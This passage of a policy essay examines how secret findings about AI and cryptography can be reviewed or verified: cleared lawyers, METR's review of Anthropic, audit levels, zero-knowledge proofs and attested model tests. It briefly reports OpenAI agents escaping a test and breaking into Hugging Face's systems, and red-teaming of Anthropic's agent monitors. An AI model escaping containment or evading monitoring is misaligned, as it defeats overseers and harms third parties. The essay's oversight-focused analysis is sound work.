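The government did not ban Huawei after either report. In January 2020 it decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. In July it decided on a ban, after new American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer manage the risk. Operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. The centre's findings probably contributed to both decisions, since the NCSC already had a low opinion of Huawei's engineering. But the findings did not determine either decision, because a minister who believed them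 all could reasonably have chosen a limit or a ban.

### Lawyers who argue about secret evidence

British judges sometimes have to decide cases on evidence that one side is not allowed to see, such as an intelligence report used to justify deporting someone. Since 1997 the law has provided for *special advocates*, barristers with security clearances. The attorney general appoints them, usually taking account of the affected person's preference, and the government pays them. The advocates read the secret evidence and attend the closed hearings. They can argue that the government should disclose more, cross-examine its witnesses and try to persuade the judge that the evidence is weak. The public gets an open judgment with the secret parts left out.

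Once special advocates have read the secret evidence, they need the court's permission to discuss the case with the affected person. Suppose a secret report places a man at a meeting in Leeds on a certain day. He may have been in hospital, but the advocate can't ask him where he was without applying to the court. Advocates seldom apply, and the government gets notice when they do, which may reveal how they plan to challenge the evidence. In 2011, 57 of the 69 serving special advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair. They also complained that they had no practical way to call their own expert witnesses, which would be a serious handicap in a technical dispute.

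Lord Kerr, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, warned the same year that "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead." The law lords had already required the government to tell terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates, but that rule does not cover every kind of case.

People outside a secret process often know the innocent explanation for the evidence. In the dispute about Iraq's aluminium tubes, one of the most useful facts was Iraq's declaration that it used identical tubes for rockets. A reviewer of an AI company or an equipment maker can usually ask the staff what a strange result means, but a special advocate can ask only the government's witnesses.

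The United States has a weaker version. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance and normally hears only from the government's lawyers. Since 2015 the court has kept a list of at least five outside advisers, called *amici curiae* (friends of the court), who can get a security clearance. The judges choose them, and the court can pay them. A judge is supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, and may appoint one for technical help. The advisers have no client, and the target of the surveillance usually never learns about the case. Outsiders can sometimes read a redacted version of the court's opinion.

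Special advocates and amici have both changed results. In 2004 a Libyan known as M became the first man to win an appeal against detention without trial under Britain's emergency terrorism law. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, and Lord Woolf, then England's most senior judge, said the case showed that special advocates could secure justice for detainees. Two years later a special advocate noticed that the government had given inconsistent secret accounts of the same false passport in two cases. The discrepancy came to light because the advocate happened to be working on both. In the United States, amici argued in 2018 that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were unlawful, and the judge agreed in part. After the government lost an appeal, the FBI had to start recording its reasons for such searches before its staff read the results.

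An adviser to the court, known as an amicus, can help only in cases where one is appointed. The surveillance court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, without help from an amicus. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. His staff had compared them with the FBI's own files, which neither the judges nor an amicus would normally do.

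### METR's review of Anthropic

No statute backs private reviewers of AI companies. METR carried out its assessment at Anthropic's invitation, on terms the two had agreed. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but according to KSL it accepts access and free use of their models, some of which it uses for its own research and engineering. By August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so its finances could probably withstand the loss of a company's goodwill, but the access would be harder to replace.

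Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys and internal documents, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes their report at length. They also interviewed about 15 people on agreed topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to hand over relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers also collected data and did analysis for the project. METR considered them two of the best-informed people on the subject and would have had trouble managing without them, but a reviewer who relies on a company's own staff to gather evidence about it is unlikely to notice if something is missing.

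METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. After Anthropic's redactions, the best public evidence is a benchmark index. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but readers have to take that conclusion on trust.

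The redactions mattered more because, according to METR, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. Other specialists might have read it differently. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. Unlike the director of a nuclear laboratory, METR had no legal duty to summarise the objections.

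Secrecy can also limit criticism within a reviewing organisation. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. These restrictions protect the companies, which would probably refuse access without them, but they may also prevent sceptical colleagues from looking at the data.

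Some of METR's findings were unwelcome to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also used figures in the private version of the August report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, as Brinsa reports. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". On 10 November, five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed the change to what it expected from future models, not to METR, so the timing is only weak evidence that the review had an effect.

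The dispute then reached the British Parliament. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused in White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity, as the company had when it defended the redactions. Byrne replied the same day, in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but not to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

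Byrne has the stronger argument, though a committee of MPs would keep the report less secure than METR's offices would and would need expert help to interpret it. Anthropic can decide whether the committee sees its report, because no law gives the committee's experts or anyone else a right to look, whereas the American nuclear laboratories can't decide whether Congress sees theirs. Byrne's committee had already complained in an earlier report that independent evaluators had no guaranteed access to AI models, and had called for a regulator with the power to demand independent checks of companies' safety claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

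Anthropic has since offered METR better terms for other work. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that the company has begun giving a METR team employee-level access, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that six METR staff have company hardware and office space. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

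Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers have less freedom because they need its approval to publish. If one of them publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing or was refused approval. Anthropic also decides who gets into each tier, so an evaluator that hopes to move up has some reason to soften its criticism.

### How much access does a reviewer need?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale for describing how much an outside review of an AI company is worth. It has four levels:

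- At AI Assurance Level 1, reviewers rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. In January 2026 this was the best that anyone was doing.
- Level 2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the next goal for the leading developers.
- At level 3, reviewers take still less for granted.
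- At level 4, they can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them in any way that matters.

Nobody can yet do a review at level 3 or 4. METR's assessment in November probably falls between levels 1 and 2. It used much more private information than the usual review, but it covered one question and depended on data that Anthropic selected or prepared. Readers should therefore be fairly confident that METR reported honestly on what it saw, but less confident that it saw everything important.

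Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They would create a body to inspect the auditors, as the United States did for accountants. Some of them have an interest in the idea because they work for organisations that audit or want to, including three at METR. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready. Accountants can check a company's books in private because the rules of accounting are public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that auditors need settled standards to check against, that none exist for the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers cannot develop any while the evidence stays hidden behind expert judgement.

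Whether reviewers gain most from more access depends on what they are checking. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much they could see of the reviewed model's internals. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access. Internal access was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. When the task was to recognise lies told by four large language models, access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit, and further access sometimes didn't help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

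The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and none of the three tasks resembles an assessment like METR's, which relied on documents and interviews. Still, the second result suggests that reviewers need the deepest access when the company has a reason to cheat. The reviewers of one real incident had far less access. After OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.

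### Which features made a visible difference?

The four arrangements have different strengths:

| | Independence | Rivalry | Recorded dissent | What the public learns | Later scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear laboratories | The government pays all three | Two design laboratories, but the second review is optional | Directors must summarise red-team findings, in secret | Very little | Parts only, since no full tests |
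| Huawei centre | Huawei paid the staff, but a GCHQ official chaired the board | None | The board gave one collective view | A yearly verdict with reasons | The board checked Huawei's progress each year |
| Cleared lawyers | The state pays, but they can oppose its case | Strong, where a judge hears both sides | Their objections reach the judge | A partial judgment or opinion | Appeals, and occasional audits |
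| METR at Anthropic | No fee, but Anthropic controls access | None | Mentioned but not explained | Conclusions and a minority of the best evidence | Possible from late 2027 |

Reviewers had their clearest successes when they went back to the original material. The Huawei centre found its most awkward problem by asking whether the code it had inspected was the code in use. METR could criticise Anthropic's public statement because it had read the private one. After the Page case, the inspector general's staff looked at 29 other surveillance applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and the other 25 all had apparent errors. The Justice Department later told the court that nearly all of these errors were minor, a conclusion that also required opening the files. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents,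 and a similar exercise at OpenAI followed in October. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. By contrast, the SKIPJACK reviewers mostly examined the NSA's account of its own work.

Good evidence also supports assigning someone to oppose the official case. M's release and the FBI's new rules both followed arguments from cleared lawyers, although the judges may have had doubts of their own. This arrangement seems to work best when the opponent can get a decision overturned, as a special advocate can by persuading a judge. A red team at a nuclear laboratory can only try to persuade the director who appointed it.

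The right to publish bad news helped outsiders. Without the board's critical reports, British operators' customers would have gone on believing the three earlier, reassuring ones. Publication did less to change the companies. Huawei made no material progress in the year after the first critical report, even though its reputation and a large market were at stake.

The effect of rivalry is harder to see. Livermore's experts would very plausibly enjoy finding a mistake by Los Alamos, but the results are classified, so the public cannot count the mistakes they have found. Finding a mistake also does not guarantee that it will be corrected. In the case of the Iraqi tubes, the Energy Department's laboratories were right and still lost the vote. The effect of the rule that reports reach the president unchanged is also hard to see. The rule addresses a fault that did real damage in 2002, but nobody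 outside can compare the reports from before and after it took effect.

It is unclear how much it matters who pays the reviewers. Research on cancer drugs suggests that it matters a lot, yet Huawei's own employees supplied the evidence against Huawei. They had protections that most company-funded reviewers lack, including a board with a government chair and a yearly audit of their independence. The British government also granted their clearances, and Huawei could not revoke them. The Huawei centre's example suggests that any federally funded research centres that assess AI models should have a right to publish their verdicts even if the Defense Department objects.

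None of the four arrangements keeps a public record of its reviewers' predictions and how they turned out, which Goldman thought might be a layperson's best evidence. METR has taken a first step toward one, perhaps unintentionally. Its assessment of bottlenecks at Anthropic covered the following 12 months, so by November 2027 outsiders should be able to tell whether a significant one appeared, if Anthropic publishes enough information.

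## Can a secret finding be verified without revealing it?

When reviewers examine a secret, outsiders usually have to take their word for what they found. Cryptographers can prove some findings to people who never see the secret, though the simplest of their methods proves the least.

### Commitments

A *commitment* fixes a secret text now so that its author can prove later what it said. Scientists have used commitments since the seventeenth century. According to Arbesman's *Timestamping Science and Magical Text*, Isaac Newton recorded his claim to parts of calculus by counting how often each letter occurred in a Latin sentence and including only the counts in his correspondence. Galileo scrambled a sentence about the odd shape of Saturn. Johannes Kepler tried to unscramble it and got a different sentence, which said that Mars had two moons, as astronomers confirmed more than 200 years later.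 But if the same letters can make two sentences, their author can wait and see which one to claim.

Modern commitments use a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a code, or to calculate a text from its code.

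People can still guess the text behind a hash. In late November 2026, before Anthropic published its lattice papers, someone who knew the main paper's title posted a hash of it. thezvi names the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson as the poster, while The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) says the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi shared the hash; both may have done so. A security researcher, Michael Debono, then posted a possible title beginning "Quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral lattices". Its hash matched, and The Block repeated the calculation to check. According to Scott Aaronson, as reported in *Anthropic makalesi kripto dünyasını ikiye böldü*, the researcher had used AI models to guess the title.

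Guessing works because a computer can test titles quickly. At ten million a second, it would test a trillion candidates in about 28 hours. The rumours had also already narrowed the subject.

The poster could have prevented this by adding a *salt*, a long random string, to the title before hashing it. With a salt of 128 random bits, someone who guessed the exact title would still have to find the right one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. Trying them all would take about 11 million years at a trillion trillion guesses a second. After the paper came out, the poster could have revealed the salt, and anyone could have hashed it with the title to check that the result matched the posted hash.

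A commitment of this kind proves to everyone that its author had the text by a certain date, as long as the hash function is sound and the record of the date is reliable. It doesn't prove that the text is true or important. A false sentence can be hashed too, and the hash of Anthropic's title contributed to several days of alarm about a paper that had no practical use to an attacker. An author can also cheat by committing to a hundred different predictions and revealing only the one that came true, so outsiders need to know how many commitments the author made.

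This method could still be useful to agencies. When Don Coppersmith wrote in 1994 that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis for 20 years, readers had only his word for the date. If the NSA had published a salted hash of its reviewers' reports on the new encryption weaknesses in December 2026, it could later release the reports and show that they hadn't been changed since then. It could do the same with the classified threshold for covered frontier models, to show that it hadn't moved the threshold after seeing a particular model's score.

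### Public challenges

Someone who claims to have a secret code-breaking method can demonstrate it by solving problems that other people set. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. Suppose a company says it can find them quickly. A sceptic multiplies 101 by 113 and sends the company only the product, 11,413. If the company replies with the two primes, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them.

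That would prove very little, because a schoolchild could divide 11,413 by each prime in turn and succeed on the 26th attempt. If the number had 617 digits, like the RSA keys that many websites use, a correct answer would be astonishing, because no published method lets anyone factor such a number on existing computers.

The answer shows how large a number the company can handle but doesn't reveal the method. A deadline would also show roughly how fast the company can work. The sceptic couldn't tell whether the company had found a new idea or had spent a fortune on computers. For many purposes this wouldn't matter, since a bank's messages would be readable either way.

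The sceptic has to choose the number, because the company could otherwise multiply two primes it already knew. Other people must then trust that the sceptic hasn't told the company the answer. Elliptic curves avoid this problem because a public procedure can turn any agreed text, such as the next day's newspaper headline, into two points on a curve. The company then has to find the multiplier that connects them, which nobody knows beforehand.

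One successful test is enough if a lucky guess is practically impossible. But some attacks only distinguish encrypted messages from random noise, and a guesser would be right half the time. The sceptic would then need about 20 correct answers in a row, which a guesser would have about a one in a million chance of giving.

The challenge used to test a claimed attack can be a smaller version of the real system. Anthropic's researchers made their most dramatic attack on the HAWK signature scheme against HAWK-256, which exists only as a target for code-breakers, according to The Hacker News (2026). The versions meant for use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. A sceptic can confirm that someone has recovered a HAWK-256 key by asking for a signed message, but the message doesn't show how the attack performs on larger keys. Outsiders could work that out only because Anthropic also published the mathematics.

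A company that solved challenges for anyone would be running a code-breaking service, since a thief could submit a bank's public key and call it a challenge. The company would have to accept only problems that came from a public procedure or from people it trusted.

Challenges also cannot verify attacks that nobody can run yet. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, made this point about Anthropic's lattice result, which needs a kind of quantum computer that does not exist. Challenges may work better for the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported privately. If the only obstacle to running those attacks is the amount of computing they need, the companies could solve a series of smaller challenges faster than published methods allow, and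 outsiders could judge the trend. But this would also show everyone which algorithm was affected.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else about it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to prove to Bob that her two bags contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number.

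1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair, and uses a different number for each pair.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to confirm that the buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets and accepts the proof if the totals are equal.

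If both bags hold 40 marbles and the last two buckets held 731 each, Bob counts 771 in both. He can't tell whether this is 731 plus 40 or 721 plus 50.

Suppose Alice is cheating, and her bags hold 40 and 50 marbles. She could prepare one unequal pair of buckets, with 731 and 721 marbles, so that both totals come to 771. But this works only if Bob leaves that pair until last, which has a probability of 1/10. If they repeat the procedure with fresh buckets each time, the probability that she goes undetected in all *n* rounds is (1/10)ⁿ, or one in a million after six rounds.

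The proof convinces Bob because he knows he chose at random. A film of it wouldn't convince anyone who suspected he and Alice had agreed on the choices beforehand. To make a proof that strangers can check, cryptographers replace Bob with a hash function, which computes the choices from material Alice has already fixed.

The same methods can prove that a program has a security flaw. A researcher simulates the computer that runs the program, gives it a secret malicious input, and proves that the simulation ended in a state that should be impossible, such as one where a stranger has an administrator's powers. Readers learn that some input has this effect, but not which one. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, note that earlier researchers seem to have tried this mainly on flaws that were already public.

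In March 2026, Babbush's team, most of whom work at Google, announced a method that would let a future quantum computer use fewer resources to break the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum. They withheld the circuit, the list of basic operations the computer would perform, and published a zero-knowledge proof about it instead. SecurityWeek reports that Google developed this approach together with the US government.

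### What Google proved

Most of the work in the attack consists of adding points on the curve. Google proved that it had a circuit for this addition that used at most 1,175 qubits (the units of a quantum computer's memory) and 2.7 million of an especially costly operation, the Toffoli gate. It proved the same for a second circuit with more qubits and fewer gates. An ordinary computer can simulate these particular circuits, so Google wrote a program to check them:

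1. The program hashed the secret circuit and published the hash as a commitment.
2. It used the circuit itself to generate 9,024 random test inputs, so that the researchers couldn't pick easy ones.
3. It ran the circuit on every input, checked the answers and counted the qubits and gates.
4. Other software produced a short proof that the program had finished without finding an error.

A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. The probability has to be this small because nobody watches the tests being run, so a cheat could change a faulty circuit slightly, get a new set of test inputs and try again in private. Even after a trillion trillion attempts, the chance of success would be only about one in a quadrillion.

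The proof doesn't cover the complete attack. Babbush and colleagues calculate that the attack would take 28 additions of about 2.9 million gates each, including about 200,000 for looking up values in a table. The total is about 81 million gates, below the 90 million they announced. Specialists can check this calculation because it uses methods that other researchers had already published. But Google also said that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a key in about nine minutes, which depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built. The nine-minute estimate was reported in the news, but it is much less certain than the gate count.

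On 17 April, Trail of Bits published a forged proof of an even better circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original software accepted it as genuine. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the forgery exploited mistakes in Google's checking program. One let a circuit use Toffoli gates without the program counting them. Another let it reset a qubit to zero in a way that no quantum circuit could.

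The mathematics of the proof worked, and it correctly showed that Google's program had accepted a circuit, but the program accepted circuits it should have rejected. The programmers had left out some routine safety checks, presumably because each extra step adds to the computation needed to produce such a proof. Google corrected the program, and Trail of Bits said that the company's scientific claims were unaffected. Someone who relies on such a proof no longer has to trust Google's physicists about the size of the circuit, but does have to trust the people who wrote the checking program and the software it depends on. Outsiders could inspect the program, however, which is how Trail of Bits found the mistakes.

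Google itself also pointed out that a large enough quantum computer could forge the proof, because the proof system relies on elliptic curves.

Hiding the circuit seems to have gained little time. On 30 May, Eigen Labs started a public contest for better circuits using Google's checking software, and more than 100 people contributed. The organisers scored each circuit by multiplying its qubits by its Toffoli gates, so lower scores were better. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports that the best score fell by 86% in about two months, to 1.496 billion. The better of Google's two secret circuits scores about 3 billion. The contestants did not claim outright victory, because Google had counted some resources differently. They also knew from Google's proof roughly what was possible, which must have encouraged them.

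If OpenAI's and Anthropic's private findings include an attack that software can check, the companies could in principle give a similar proof that the check succeeded. But a zero-knowledge proof hides only the evidence for a claim, and in December the government also withheld the claim itself when it would not say which algorithm was weak. The companies would have to name the algorithm before anyone could verify the claim.

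### Proving that a warhead is real

Weapons inspectors face the same problem with physical objects. If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, each will want to know that the other is not handing over fakes, but neither will let foreigners study its designs. One solution is a machine that measures each warhead and shows only a green or red light. The inspectors then worry that the warhead's owner has rigged the machine, and the owner worries that it is recording secrets.

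*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method in which nobody measures the secret. It compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one the inspector picked from a deployed missile. Neutrons pass through each object into detectors behind it, and dense parts block more of them. In the version the Princeton group later built, the detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles. The tubes have no electronics to tamper with, and the bubbles remain from one exposure to the next.

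1. The two sides agree on a total, such as 1,200 bubbles in every detector.
2. The owner, working alone, loads two sets of detectors with the "negative" of the reference warhead. Where the warhead would let through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles, the owner puts in 500 beforehand.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under test.
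4. Both sides watch as neutrons pass through the two objects, and check that the beam has the agreed strength.
5. They count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector has about 1,200.

The inspector would get the same result, including the random variation in the counts, with no warhead in the way, and so learns nothing about the design. If the tested object is a fake, some detectors will have too many bubbles or too few.

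The owner could prepare one of the two sets to suit the fake. The trick works only if the inspector puts that set behind the fake, so its chance of success is 1/2 in each round and 1/32 over five rounds. Cheating also risks exposing the owner's secrets, because the inspector would learn something from the wrong counts about how the objects differ.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium as stand-ins for warheads, with seven detectors behind them. A matching arrangement of cubes gave counts that differed from the agreed total by no more than chance would explain. The test clearly exposed three fakes, in which the researchers had swapped the two sides, added a steel cube or removed one. A fourth,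 in which they had replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one, was harder to detect because a genuine object would produce counts at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time. They suggested repeating the test or using a stricter one in such cases.

They also calculated the odds with more objects. If there are ten, including the reference, and a straightforward comparison misses a fake 10% of the time, an owner using the best strategy would have a 19% chance of escaping detection in one round. The team thought this might be enough to deter cheating, and the inspector can ask for another round.

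Only the inspector in the room gets this proof at first hand. Everyone else has to believe that the inspector chose at random and watched carefully. The inspector must in turn trust that the reference warhead is real, and that nobody has switched anything between the missile and the test. If the reference is a fake, other fakes that match it will pass.

Judging the whole scheme also takes expertise in several fields. For *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues), Sandia National Laboratories assembled specialists in radiation detectors, cryptography and arms control.

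*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a test of a method that can distinguish isotopes, which are different forms of the same element. A bomb needs particular isotopes of uranium or plutonium, and a fake with exactly the right shape could be made from the wrong one. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) deals with the records that countries would exchange about their warheads.

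### Testing an AI model without handing it over

An AI company doesn't want to give outsiders its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and testers don't want to give the company their questions, since it could train the model on them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that only NIST has. But the model still has to be run on the questions, and if testers send them to the company's servers, the company can keep a copy.

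Secure hardware offers a way around this. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read. A test might go as follows:

1. The company loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the testers load their encrypted questions.
2. The chip decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the score.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the model and the test, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in.

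Such a signed statement is an *attestation*. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can use it to confirm which test ran on which model. This would stop a company from substituting a tamer model for the real one, which auditors in experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho could hardly detect without access to a model's internals. If the machines that serve customers also produced attestations, outsiders could compare the two hashes to see whether the public was using the model the testers examined. The Huawei centre in Britain never managed to show that the code it inspected was the code in use.

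Verification that relies on a secure chip is trustworthy only if the manufacturer has kept its keys safe and nobody has opened the chip. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, often with physical access to the machine, and an AI company has physical access to its own computers. Testers could reduce the risk by putting the hardware in a building that neither side controls.

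A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip, but it would take far more computation. A secure chip does the calculation once, at close to normal speed, and signs the result. Google's proof covered several billion steps of a simulated processor. An AI model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word or part of a word, and a serious test may need thousands of long answers. Proof systems designed for neural networks are more efficient than Google's general-purpose one, but proving a full evaluation of a leading model would still take a huge amount of computation.

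The US government has shown some interest in private testing. NIST reports that CAISI signed a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data and models that remain under their owners' control. The agreement commits them to work on the problem together, but it does not show that CAISI has used the methods on an unreleased model.

An attested score can still mislead. If a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about nine points either way, so a company that ran the test ten times could pick a flattering result and publish a genuine attestation of it. Testers can prevent this by controlling how often the test runs. They also have to decide what the score is supposed to measure. NIST's guidance, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to interpret their results.

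### What no proof can settle

| Method | What it proves | Who can check it | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted commitment | The author had this text by this date | Anyone, once the author reveals the text and salt | The hash function and the record of the date |
| Public challenge | The claimant can solve problems of this size | Anyone | Whoever set the problem, unless a public procedure did |
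| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret passed a stated check | Anyone with the software | The checking program and the proof system |
| Warhead comparison | This object matches the reference | The inspector who was there | The reference and the guarding of both objects |
| Attested AI test | This test gave this score on this model | Anyone with the chip maker's public key | The chip maker and the security of the machine |

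These methods suit existence findings best. An attack that works on a fresh key works even if the person demonstrating it is untrustworthy. For an absence finding, testers could prove that a model failed at 10,000 hacking tasks, but the proof would be just as valid if they had given the model a hopeless prompt. The Trail of Bits forgery was a similar failure, because the software proved that a flawed check had succeeded. People can find such mistakes only by examining the test, so testers who keep the whole test secret lose much of the benefit of proving that it ran.

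Effort is easier to prove than thoroughness. CIRG wanted an account of failed attacks on encryption, and an AI company could support one with attested records of how many attempts its models had made and how much computing they had used. Those records could not show which approaches nobody had thought of. The American laboratories that tested samples of yellow rain for toxins could have proved that they ran every test as they said, but that proof would not have shown that they also needed to look at the powder under a microscope.

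A correct proof can make a bad argument more persuasive. Suppose the CIA could have proved to every member of Congress in 2002, without revealing anything about centrifuge design, that Iraq's aluminium tubes could work in a centrifuge. Congress would then have had even less reason to ask whether the tubes were for rockets.

How serious a danger is depends partly on future events. Google could prove the size of its circuit because the circuit already existed and a computer could run it 9,024 times. The owner of a Bitcoin wallet also needs to know when someone will build a quantum computer large enough to run the circuit, which Google can only forecast.

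## Which decisions about AI can rest on secret findings?

Officials often have to act before anyone can prove a finding, and how sure they need to be depends on the decision. Suppose that acting costs an amount C whether or not the finding is true, and averts a loss L if it is true. If the probability that the finding is true is p, acting averts p × L on average. That is worth the cost when:

p > C/L

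Suppose an official responsible for a network could spend $10 million on an upgrade that would avert $200 million in losses if a reported weakness proved serious. L is 20 times C, so the threshold for upgrading is a 5% chance that the weakness is serious. If the official already puts that chance at 10%, they should upgrade, and a secret warning wouldn't change the decision. A secret reassurance could, so the official has more reason to check a reassurance than a warning. If a specialist who is right nine times in ten said the weakness was not serious, the chance would fall to about 1.2%, and the official should not upgrade.

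If the upgrade would avert a loss of only $15 million, L is 1.5 times C and the threshold is about 67%. One warning raises the probability to 50%, which is not enough. If there is an even chance that three warnings all rest on one judgement, they raise it to 64%, which is still just short. Three independent warnings raise it to 99%.

Three warnings are enough if the chance that the specialists share a judgement is below about 44%, so the official doesn't need to know that chance exactly. Someone who can't tell 40% from 50% may choose wrongly, but the mistake would be cheap, because at 64% the upgrade costs $10 million and averts $9.6 million on average.

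### Waiting and changing course

An official can also wait for better evidence. In the $15 million case, upgrading after a single warning loses $2.5 million on average. Suppose the official first asks a second, independent specialist who is equally good. Half the time the second specialist will also say "serious", which raises the probability to 90% and makes the upgrade worth $3.5 million on average. The rest of the time the official will not upgrade. Asking is therefore worth $1.75 million on average, minus any harm from the delay. With encryption, that harm includes any messages an adversary copies in the meantime and reads later.

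Officials need less evidence for a step they can undo. If they pause a project for a month and the finding turns out to be wrong, they have delayed the project by a month. Releasing an AI model is harder to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with it.

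### Urging owners to replace their encryption

Owners already had public reasons to migrate when the NSA told them in December 2026 to hurry. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a quantum computer could threaten today's encryption, as Daniel Gardham of the University of Surrey explained in the Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. American and British authorities had also set a goal of finishing the migration by the start of 2031.

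The secret finding therefore has to justify only the extra cost of acting sooner. Suppose the owner in the $15 million case would have to spend the $10 million in three years anyway, and that the loss would come before then. At 5% interest, spending the money now costs about $1.4 million extra, so the threshold falls from 67% to about 9%. If rushing adds $2 million in overtime and mistakes, the threshold is about 22%. One competent warning is enough to meet either threshold.

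The specialists are vouching for a finding that the weakness exists and a judgement of how soon it will matter. If they are wrong, the owners bear the cost, which will be harder for a small water company to absorb than for a large technology firm. Owners can ignore advice, so they don't need a formal appeal, but they need to know which systems to replace first. If a regulator turned the advice into a deadline, owners would need a way to ask for more time.

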